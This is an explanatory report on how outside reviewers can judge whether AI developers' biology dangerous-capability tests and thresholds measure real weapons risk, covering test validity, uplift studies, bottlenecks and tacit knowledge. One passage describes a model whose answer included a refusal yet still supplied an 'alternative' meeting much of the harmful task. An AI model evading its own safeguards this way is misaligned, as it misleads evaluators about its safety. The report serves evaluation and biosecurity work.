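# Independent checks on whether AI developers' dangerous-capability tests measure what they claim to measure

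## What developers test and what an outside check confirms

Dangerous-capability tests are exams and practical exercises that AI developers give their models to find out whether the models could help someone cause mass harm. Biological weapons are a main concern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests on their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. In an outside check, someone who does not work for the developer tries to establish whether the developer has interpreted the results correctly.

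Biological misuse is hard to police because the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that a model that can guide laboratory experiments may speed up drug discovery, but may also help people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats. OpenAI added that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

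No AI-enabled biological attack had happened when Transformer, a news outlet, published *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* in February 2026. Evaluators therefore have no real cases to compare test scores with, which makes the tests harder to judge.

### Thresholds and proxies

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a developer considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, company policies for managing catastrophic risk that require stricter safeguards once a model passes a threshold. Twelve companies published a framework after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for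 each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human once connected to equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. These definitions may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

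Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly separates non-novel from novel weapons. Under the policy, a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom the work would otherwise require.

These definitions describe a difference between what people can do with the model and what they could do without it, which a test that the model takes alone does not measure. OpenAI compares what a novice can do with the model to what one could do with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

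No one can directly measure how much a model would help a novice build a bioweapon, since that would mean asking novices to build one. Developers therefore use proxy tests, which substitute safe tasks for hazardous ones. OpenAI runs automated proxies with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as signs that a model may have the dangerous capability. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as questioning by experts or studies in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle physical biological material). If the automated scores stay below the thresholds, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI has conceded that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a bioweapon. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations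 it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Developers have often acted because they were unsure what a model could do. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because its tests no longer allowed it to rule out confidently that the model could help people with basic science backgrounds. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT agent*, its safety documentation for that product, that it was treating the system as High without definitive evidence that the system met the definition. Both companies had lost the ability to make a rule-out, the conclusion that a model lacks a capability of concern, but neither had made a rule-in, the conclusion from testing that a model has one.

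### The main biology tests

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote many of the best-known tests, including the first five in the table. FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote LAB-Bench.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Answer 322 questions on practical virology, mostly about troubleshooting experiments |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answer similar questions on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs |
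| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer similar questions on pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse |
| World Class Bio | Write free-form answers to 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could handle |
| ABC-Bench | Complete tasks that combine biology with software and laboratory automation |
| LAB-Bench | Answer multiple-choice questions on the work of a research assistant, such as reading figures and planning protocols |
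| BioLP-bench | Show an understanding of written laboratory protocols |
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | Answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security |

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities more directly than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes evaluations of general scientific knowledge and reasoning from evaluations of hazardous biological knowledge, which is the detailed knowledge required for a particular step towards a weapon. A high score on LAB-Bench is mainly evidence that a model would make a useful research assistant, and it would take a separate argument to show that the score is also evidence of danger.

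### Three kinds of evaluation

In August 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, described a new group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sorts evaluations into three kinds by what their findings can establish, and states that none of them "directly measure biological risk".

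**Capability evaluations** measure how well a model, or a system built around it, performs on specified tasks. Between 2 and 9 April 2026, for example, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filter on biological content switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. That score measures performance on those questions, and it can be compared with an older model's score only if the testers used comparable systems and procedures and the questions are still hard enough to separate one model from another. A change of setting can also shift the result. NTI gives the example of running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, a detail that evaluators do not always report.

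**Safeguard evaluations** measure whether controls such as refusals and filters prevent harmful assistance. A good result is evidence that the controls worked in the configuration tested, not that the underlying model lacks the dangerous capability, which may reappear if someone bypasses the controls.

These two kinds of result are easy to confuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so counting refusals as wrong answers would have made the model look very weak. SecureBio instead scored the questions it did answer, and on those it outperformed GPT-5.5. Counting refusals can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. On one protein design task, GPT-5.5's response included a refusal in every run but still earned marks, because it went on to describe an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task.

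**Uplift studies** estimate how much more people achieve with a model than they, or a similar group, achieve without it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes one published in February 2026 by Active Site, another Cambridge non-profit. Active Site gave 153 people with minimal experience of biology wet-lab tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four participants with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five in a group with only the internet, and the researchers found no significant uplift. The result is surprising given the VCT scores, but with only nine completions in all, the trial could have missed a modest effect. NTI says the interpretation of any uplift study depends partly on its statistical power, who took part, what they had to do and what resources they had.

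None of this measures risk, because risk depends on who is trying to do harm, where, and by what route. A threat model specifies those things. NTI holds that to infer a change in risk, an evaluator needs a threat model and evidence that the measured capability would ease a bottleneck on the route or make the harm more severe. A rising score on a knowledge test may indicate little change in risk if attackers still lack materials or hands-on skill. Evidence that a system can troubleshoot failed experiments may support a stronger conclusion if being unable to troubleshoot would otherwise have stopped the attackers.

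### Replication and validation

The terms for judging a test come from educational and psychological measurement, and the theory exam for a driving licence illustrates them. The *construct* is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure, in this case safe driving. The score is only the number of right answers about road signs and stopping distances. *Reliability* is how consistent the score is. A candidate who sits two equivalent papers should get about the same mark on both, whoever marks them. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the mark. The mark may be good evidence that a candidate knows the signs but poor evidence that she can join a motorway, so any claim that the exam is valid must specify the interpretation.

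If a second examiner doubts the candidate's pass on a written driving exam and gives her the same paper again, a second pass replicates the result, but she could pass both times without ever having driven. Validating the exam as a measure of driving requires different evidence, such as a road test or the accident records of people who passed. Results can replicate perfectly even when the test is faulty. For instance, if the answer key contains a mistake, every good candidate loses the same mark every time.

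SecureBio ran the VCT on GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0%, with a margin of 0.3 points. Those runs are strong evidence that the score is repeatable, but they are not evidence of whether a model that scores 52% could help a struggling novice complete a real experiment. NTI notes that full reporting of settings and procedures can show why two results differ, but cannot establish that two methods measure the same construct. An outside evaluator who uses a new test does more than replicate the developer's result, though the new test also needs validating.

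### From a score to a claim about danger

Inferring from a test score whether a model is dangerous takes several steps, and each can fail even if the others hold. An outside reviewer can examine these steps as seven premises.

1. **The named capability is a bottleneck.** A bottleneck is a step on the path to harm that a given actor could not complete without help, so that removing it raises the risk. If attackers could already manage the step, a model's skill at it adds little. Transformer reports that the barriers to biological attacks are themselves hard to identify.

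2. **The test items cover that capability.** This is *content validity*: the items have to be relevant to the construct and cover it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the group built the VCT because exam-style questions miss troubleshooting, a major part of successful laboratory work.

3. **The score reflects the capability and not general ability.** A model might do well because it has read a great deal of biology, or because it is good at spotting the likely option in a multiple-choice list. *Discriminant validity* is the name for a test's freedom from such influences.

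4. **The score is calibrated.** Calibration fixes what a score means by tying it to human performance, a threshold or a level of risk. A bare 52% sounds like a narrow pass. It looks different beside a human baseline, the score of a defined group of people under stated conditions: experts averaged about 22% on the portions of the VCT that they took.

5. **For a rule-out, the testers saw the model at full strength.** Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI regards any single round of it as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

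6. **Scores track what people achieve with the model.** This is *criterion validity*, the power of a score to predict an outcome outside the test, such as success in a laboratory. The Active Site trial is a reason to doubt that it comes automatically.

7. **The reviewer had the access and independence to check all this.** Developers withhold some evidence for good reason, including hazardous questions and answers. A reviewer has to see that material or rely on an attestation, a signed statement from an outside party that has seen it and reports what it found.

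The importance of each premise depends on the conclusion. Weak elicitation casts doubt on a low score but not on a high one. General ability has roughly the opposite effect, since it can inflate a high score but makes a low one more reassuring. Doubts about the premises also add up. A reviewer who was 90% sure of each of the first four premises and of the sixth, and who treated the doubts as independent, would be only about 59% sure that all five held. The figure is an illustration, because real doubts probably overlap. If a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true.

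Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published in September 2026, outside reviewers working from public evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached it. However, they suspected that one automated test had given the model too small a budget to show its full ability (the fifth premise), and said they could not be certain without more information (the seventh).

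## Which capabilities experts call necessary for harm

Before anyone can write a test for dangerous capabilities, someone has to decide which steps towards a biological attack would stop an attacker without AI help. Experts disagree about which steps these are, mainly because they dispute whether attackers mostly lack knowledge, which a chatbot can supply, or practical skill, materials and laboratories, which it cannot supply directly.

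### What counts as a bottleneck

A step is a bottleneck only if the attack would fail without it and the actor in question could not complete it without help.

If an attack could succeed without a step, help with that step is useful but not necessary. A model that summarises research papers might save an attacker a week, but the attacker could have read the papers. Other steps are necessary but already common, so the attacker can do them without a model's help. For instance, every attacker needs some basic microbiology, which textbooks teach. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that much, and perhaps all, of the sensitive knowledge chatbots offer is already available to people who are good at searching.

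In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) say that a model that only repeats public information is unlikely to change what attackers can do. They add that finding or combining that information far faster than a person could would be a form of uplift. Saving time probably matters most for an actor who would otherwise have run out of money or patience.

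None of the main biology tests measures a sufficient capability, meaning one that would be enough by itself to complete an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat. An actor may also face several bottlenecks at once. If a model raises someone's chance of completing one step from 1% to 50%, but they have no chance of completing the next, the attack still fails. A reviewer therefore has to ask which obstacles would remain after the model had helped.

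### The answer changes with the actor

No step is a bottleneck for everyone. Suppose a model is very good at working out why an experiment failed. A novice who doesn't know what to change may give up without that help, so troubleshooting is a bottleneck for the novice. A trained biologist routinely deals with failed experiments, so the model only saves some time. A state programme can assign specialists to the problem, and its bottleneck is more likely to be something else, perhaps large-scale production.

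Ackerman and colleagues similarly think a model adds risk for a small extremist cell mainly by helping it obtain and use any agent at all, while for a state the added risk could come from industrial production or new agents. They want tests to cover low-skill actors because these actors are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model's help and can still do substantial harm.

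*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research non-profit GovAI, estimates that 20% of people with doctorates in wet-lab biology could already synthesise a virus in a laboratory, compared with 1% of science and engineering graduates. In a scenario where AI can coach people through laboratory work, the shares rise to 40% and 11%. These figures are assumptions, and the ten-point rise among graduates is part of how Righetti defines the scenario.

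Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that modest help to a state may have larger consequences than a lot of help to a lone actor, because the state can combine it with specialist staff and advanced facilities. They treat insiders as a separate case, since an employee with authorised access to a laboratory has already passed the checks that would stop an outsider. They recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for each group.

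A threat model records these choices. Righetti's covers individuals and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus, and leaves anthrax and state programmes for separate analysis. It lists three technical barriers, each with an AI capability that would weaken it: finding a virus capable of causing an epidemic, acquiring the laboratory skills, and planning an operation that the authorities do not stop.

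Anyone writing a threat model also has to decide how much weight to give past attempts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced SecureBio's test of AI agents in biology, recommends using both historical attempts and the capabilities that new technology may bring. If a developer says that troubleshooting is "a barrier to bioweapons" without naming an actor or a path, a reviewer cannot check the claim, because it is true of some people and false of others.

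### How experts make the lists

Past weapons programmes provide most of the direct evidence, but there are few of them and people interpret them differently. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed no one. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay based on interviews with biologists and biosecurity experts, attributes the failure to inexperience with the specific steps involved. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on the essay that the cult was unusually incompetent, so other groups might not repeat its mistakes.

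Interviews can bring in more recent knowledge. NTI consulted 21 experts from universities, industry and policy in late 2025 for a forecast of how AI and biology would develop over three years. Interviewers can ask experts to explain their reasons, but they also choose whom to interview and which answers to emphasise.

Righetti broke the threat model into six quantities, such as how many people could make a virus and how many of those would try. In a structured survey, six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting) each gave their own estimates of these quantities. Their typical estimates were close to Righetti's, with wide uncertainty. Because they estimated each quantity separately, a reader can see which assumption causes a disagreement.

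The most detailed method is to break an attack into tasks. Ackerman and colleagues did this for bacterial weapons in the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework of December 2025. The team drafted an outline and asked ten biosecurity experts to criticise it, which produced nine categories divided into 27 elements. The experts then listed what an attacker would have to do for each element, leaving out tasks common to all terrorism and anything likely to change within five years. After merging duplicates, the team had 117 tasks.

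| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Deciding on a biological weapon | 15 |
| Target selection | 7 |
| Choice of agent | 8 |
| Acquisition | 24 |
| Production | 20 |
| Weaponisation | 10 |
| Delivery and execution | 15 |
| Attack enhancement | 5 |
| Operational security | 13 |

Forty of the tasks concern the decision to use a biological weapon, the target, attack enhancement or operational security, which involve little or no laboratory work. A panel of only virologists would probably have missed many of them.

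Next, seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. At least three people worked on each task. The team removed questions that were unclear, repetitive, easy to answer without AI or not specific to biological attacks, and kept 1,361.

The experts also marked each task as "Essential" or "Preferred but not necessary". An essential task is a bottleneck only if it is also hard to do, which rules out tasks a graduate student could do using a library. The team partly accounted for difficulty by removing easy questions, but how easy a question is to answer may not match how easy the task is to do. The experts also rated how much AI might help with each task, from "None" to "Extensive", and Ackerman and colleagues call these ratings subjective.

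The published outline includes acquiring knowledge and expertise as an element but gives it no tasks, and a note beside it says that none are required. The team may have reasoned that expertise is part of every other task. The omission matters for the dispute over practical skill because some scholars consider expertise the main obstacle.

### Whether practical skill is the real limit

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people struggle to put into words. The scientist Michael Polanyi made the idea well known by arguing that science depends on habits and skills passed on through practice as well as on written methods. Biologists often describe their training as an apprenticeship.

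Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, uses historical evidence to argue that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed instructions and samples but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the method to the site took three more years of experiments. A novice with instructions from a chatbot would probably do worse than these professionals did.

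She argues that AI does not solve this problem, because novices cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even correct advice does not give them laboratory skills. A team that has worked together for years also has shared knowledge that is lost when it breaks up, and an organisation's habits can help or hinder learning. Learning is especially hard in secret programmes, because secrecy limits who can talk to whom. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she added that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve.

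Peppin and colleagues place more emphasis on the whole chain of steps needed to cause harm. Information comes early in that chain, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment, specialist training and a well-resourced laboratory. In 2024 they knew of no empirical study linking better access to information with success at the later steps, and they concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Their conclusion about the models is now out of date because models have improved a great deal since, but an attacker still has to complete the later steps.

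Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND. They break practical success into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model can describe each one in words. Their main example is the Norwegian extremist who carried out a bombing in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, but used online sources to teach himself to make explosives and solved problems as they arose. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

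They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the models' guidance accurate. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise thinks language models can partly replace know-how that once took decades to acquire.

The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can teach himself difficult technical work. It is much weaker evidence about how often people succeed, because nobody knows how many others tried and failed. Small mistakes may also matter more in biology than in chemistry. Olvera explains that a trace of contamination usually makes little difference in chemistry, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture. The conversations with AI models are evidence that the models can give good instructions, but they leave open Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's question of whether a novice could follow them.

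The Soviet case also has limits, because the staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to manufacture a weapon for a state. Ackerman and colleagues note that scaling up production matters most for state programmes and for agents that do not spread from person to person. A small group with a different aim might therefore never face some of the problems that delayed the Soviet plant.

Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as no longer tacit once someone can express it, so anything a model can explain doesn't count. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that such definitions cover only the knowledge that is easiest to write down. The term is too broad to be useful on a list of bottlenecks, and reviewers should ask developers which skill they mean.

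Bodily skill is the kind of tacit knowledge that text conveys least well. Olvera's example is pipetting, the transfer of tiny amounts of liquid, which depends on thumb pressure and the liquid's thickness. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Other tacit knowledge is closer to judgement, such as recognising which step probably ruined an experiment. An experienced colleague can often explain such a judgement when asked, and a model may be able to do the same.

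Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, use this distinction to interpret test results. They accept that multiple-choice questions do not measure physical skill, but they do not find that virologists consider it much more important than other obstacles. They think high scores on practical questions should still worry anyone who sees tacit knowledge in general as the barrier. That is reasonable for judgement and troubleshooting, but high scores give little reason to think that a novice's physical skill has improved.

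The two sides disagree about laboratories in a similar way. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. The usual reply is that many people already work in one. Peppin and colleagues mention estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. They present the number as a sign of how high the barrier is, but it also means that a lack of skills or materials would not stop those people.

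Equipment may also become less of an obstacle. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection that equipment and materials are the "true" bottleneck by citing laboratory automation and outsourcing. It also argues that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome shortages of equipment or materials. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, automated laboratories need experts to set them up for each new kind of work.

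The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different people. The case for practical skill as a barrier is strongest for novices working alone. Chan and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in September 2026, still found that physical execution held people back much more than digital work did. The case is weakest for trained biologists with a laboratory, who already have the skill and equipment. Brent and McKelvey criticize existing tests for overlooking this group. The present evidence gives developers good grounds to list practical skill as a bottleneck for novices, but not to rule out danger from skilled users on that basis.

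### How a reviewer can test the list

Reviewers should first consider who the experts were. The ten experts behind the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework had current or past ties to organizations including the FBI, the US National Intelligence Council, medical and public health schools, and a microbiology institute. That range is well suited to a list that covers both laboratory work and security. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, none of the experts had ever planned or carried out a biological attack, and that a determined attacker might find a route the experts had not imagined.

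The choice of experts can also bias a list. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an earlier essay in the series that includes *Tacit Knowledge*, claims that the people who understand these risks best work in laboratories and government and rarely write about them, while advocacy groups have incentives to stress the worst cases. The essay offers this as an explanation for alarm in public debate. A developer has the opposite incentive if a shorter list of bottlenecks would make its model look safer. A reviewer therefore needs to know the experts' names or at least their professions, who paid them, and how many had recent laboratory experience.

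A list should also record where experts disagreed. Ackerman and colleagues explain how they combined the experts' comments but do not report which items were disputed, so a reader cannot tell whether nine out of ten experts called a task essential or only six. The experts also started from the team's own outline, which may have steered them towards its categories. It would be better to ask each expert for a list before showing them anyone else's, then publish how many experts supported each item and why the others did not.

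The same ten experts helped write the outline and then, according to the paper, validated it. Their approval is evidence that the team represented their views fairly. An independent check would use a second panel, chosen by someone other than the developer or the original team. The reviewer would give this panel the same threat model without showing it the first list, then compare the two lists. An item on both lists would be less likely to reflect the preferences of one group. If an item appeared on only one, the reviewer would first check whether the panels had pictured the same actor, since a panel picturing a state should list different capabilities from one picturing a novice.

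A fully separate panel is hard to find in such a small field. Righetti thanks Ackerman, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent, among others, for discussions and interviews. Consulting people on opposite sides of the argument is good practice, but it means that a match between Righetti's three barriers and a list by Ackerman's team would not be fully independent confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, so an outside panel may lack facts that a government panel would have.

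Each item on the list needs a condition for its removal, agreed before the evidence comes in. If people like the actor in the threat model can complete a step without AI, the capability is already common and should come off the list for that actor. A step should also come off if an attacker could succeed without it, since it was never necessary. A new commercial service that performs the step might also justify removing it. A finding that current models don't help with a step is not a reason to remove it, because the step may still be a bottleneck that the next model will relieve.

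The Active Site trial shows how hard it can be to decide whether a capability is necessary. A lack of practical skill seemed to stop most of its inexperienced participants, but a few succeeded with only the internet to help them, so the barrier was not absolute, at least in a laboratory that someone else had provided. Whether those few successes are enough to take practical skill off the list of necessary capabilities depends on how many attackers the threat model assumes. A barrier that stops most people offers considerable protection against one attacker but probably fails against a hundred.

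Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather base such decisions on observing scientists who use AI in their real experiments, including the problems they meet and how they solve them. Brent and McKelvey want tests built around their elements of success. A reviewer can work out what a test result would imply under each list without waiting for them to agree. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is a serious warning if novices mainly lack someone to tell them what went wrong, but a weaker one if they mainly lack hands-on skill. If the reviewer reports both readings, the developer can see how much its conclusion depends on which list is used.

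## Whether the test questions cover those capabilities

Once reviewers have a list of bottlenecks, they can check the test's questions against it. Content validity requires relevance, meaning that the questions concern the capabilities on the list, and coverage, meaning that each capability has enough questions. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for grading question-and-answer tests of language models, gives the example of a cybersecurity test with questions only about passwords. Every question is relevant, but a model could get full marks without knowing anything about networks.

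Any test contains a small sample of the questions its writers could have asked, so it matters how they chose them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In 12% of them, every question came from datasets that were already easy to obtain. The paper illustrates the danger with a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it would cope with larger numbers. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what their writers claimed.

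### Building a coverage table

The reviewer starts by making a table with one row for each bottleneck in the threat model and another for questions that match none of them, then assigns every test question to a row.

If a developer runs several tests, they belong in one table, because specialists often design a test to measure a single thing. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai explained that the group aims for one capability per test and then combines tests into a suite for a particular kind of attack. It would therefore be fair to criticise a developer for running only a troubleshooting test, but not to criticise the test itself for ignoring how attackers buy materials.

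Independent experts should match the test questions to capabilities without seeing the developer's labels, because a rater who reads a question already marked "troubleshooting" is likely to find troubleshooting in it. Each rater works alone, assigns each question to one of the listed capabilities or to "none", and grades how relevant the question is. The reviewer could also mix in some ordinary biology exam questions, since a rater who calls those relevant too is probably grading all the questions too generously.

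Here is an invented result for a test of 60 questions:

| Bottleneck | Questions, by the developer's labels | Questions, by the raters' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Working out why an experiment failed | 30 | 22 |
| Planning a procedure | 20 | 14 |
| Obtaining materials | 10 | 3 |
| Hands-on technique | 0 | 0 |
| Fits no row | 0 | 21 |

The raters could not match 21 of the questions, or 35% of the test, to any of the capabilities. A new model could gain many points on those questions alone without becoming any more useful to an attacker. The test has only three questions about materials, which is too few to support a conclusion, and no questions about hands-on technique.

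How much an empty row matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude. To claim that a model could take a novice all the way to a weapon, a developer would need evidence for every row. To rule that out, the developer would only need to show that the model clearly cannot help with one true bottleneck, because the novice would be stuck there regardless of what else the model can do. But a rule-out based on a single row fails if that step turns out not to be a bottleneck.

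Test reports should also give a separate score for each capability. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions on practical know-how, but whose correct answers to the other 25% together give fairly complete instructions for one task. The overall score looks reassuring even though the model could guide someone through that task. An overall score can also exaggerate a change. If 20 questions depend on the same skill, an improvement in that one skill raises the model's marks on all of them.

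### Putting a number on relevance

Psychologists and health researchers often summarise such ratings with the item-level content validity index. Each expert rates a question from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and the index is the share of experts who give it a 3 or a 4. If five of six experts give a question a 3 or a 4 for relevance to troubleshooting, its index is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

*Development and psychometric evaluation of the Feeling Safe During Surgery Scale*, a study of a patient questionnaire, applies the usual cut-offs. With five or more experts, each item needs an index of at least 0.78, and the average across all items should reach 0.90. On a panel of six, a question therefore passes if one expert objects but fails if two do. According to *Development and content validity of a questionnaire to assess knowledge about delirium*, panels of fewer than five experts must agree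 unanimously.

Small panels can agree by luck. If six raters each tossed a coin, the chance of exactly five votes for "relevant" would be 6 × 0.5⁶, or 0.094. *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* gives a formula that allows for this:

(0.833 − 0.094) ÷ (1 − 0.094) = 0.82

The correction hardly changes the result here, but when only four of the six approve a question, it lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.56.

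The choice of raters can affect the result far more than the calculation used to combine their ratings. In *Content validation of Mental Health Literacy Scale (MHLS)* (2019), two expert panels rated the same 35 questions for health workers in South Africa and Zambia. Each question was approved by at least nine of the eleven members of the first panel, but at least one was approved by only one in ten members of the second. This is another reason for the reviewer rather than the developer to pick the panel.

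The content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975, is a related but stricter measure. It depends on how many experts call an item essential, rather than useful or unnecessary. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) describes the method. It may suit bottlenecks better, since a bottleneck has to be essential. Neither measure assesses coverage, so a hundred questions about troubleshooting could each score a perfect 1.00 even if every other row had no questions.

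No well-known dangerous-capability test appears to publish an index of this kind. The closest examples in AI are tests on harmless subjects. For *NICE* (2026), a test of models' social intelligence, ten outside evaluators rated every question, and the developers kept only those that met a threshold set in advance. For *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of skill in language teaching, 221 practitioners took part in a study of 474 items. Their individual ratings were noisy, and the researchers trusted averages for each area of competence more than results for single items. A panel of six biologists would also give noisy ratings, with fewer of them to average.

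Some AI researchers use "content validity" to mean something else. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) defines it as the proportion of test samples that are free of errors. Under this definition, a biology test with no errors would have perfect content validity even if it asked about the wrong things.

### What four biology tests leave out

WMDP has the broadest range of the main biology tests, but its questions are the furthest from practical work. Academics and consultants wrote threat models, then drafted questions an attacker might face. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The biology questions follow the stages of an attack, from the idea, through designing, building and testing a pathogen, to its release. The main text of *The WMDP Benchmark* names topics for every stage except design. For release, where the harm begins, the team relied on historical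 cases and deliberately added nothing about pandemic pathogens, so coverage of that stage is limited.

The team also wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. It therefore favoured offensive knowledge and mostly left out defensive subjects such as biosafety, because deleting those from a model would hurt honest users. That is sensible for unlearning, but the resulting mix of questions does not match what an attacker has to know. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz.

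WMDP's developers defend testing knowledge because a model with a low score probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker. They accept that a model with a high score may still be safe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They also chose questions on topics that lead up to, relate to or form part of the hazardous material, expecting models that know more about these topics to know more about the hazardous material. The argument about low scores is reasonably sound, but models no longer get them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four openly available models, none of them among today's strongest, that scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, likewise says that higher accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate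 an operational weapons capability.

ProtocolQA, a section of LAB-Bench, is closer to laboratory work. Its 82 multiple-choice questions are based on published protocols in which a step has been altered or removed. The model reads about a disappointing result and has to choose the correction that would fix it. Ho and Berg object that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, and they doubt that the planted errors resemble the ones people make.

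The objection is strong, but it does not make the test worthless. A novice with a perfect protocol can still carry it out badly, and would then need to work out the cause from the bad result. ProtocolQA tests that kind of reasoning, but only for mistakes in the written protocol. Raters who had not seen the developer's labels might reasonably classify its questions as planning a procedure, and none as troubleshooting.

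The Virology Capabilities Test covers that capability much better. Virologists wrote its questions about experiments that had gone wrong, choosing problems of practical use whose answers are not on the internet. Ho and Berg consider it substantially more informative about risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it targets tacit knowledge. Its main omission, which Cai acknowledges, is conversation. The model answers one question at a time, with no follow-up, whereas a struggling novice would come back the next day with a new problem. The test also covers only virology, so a developer worried about bacteria or toxins needs another test.

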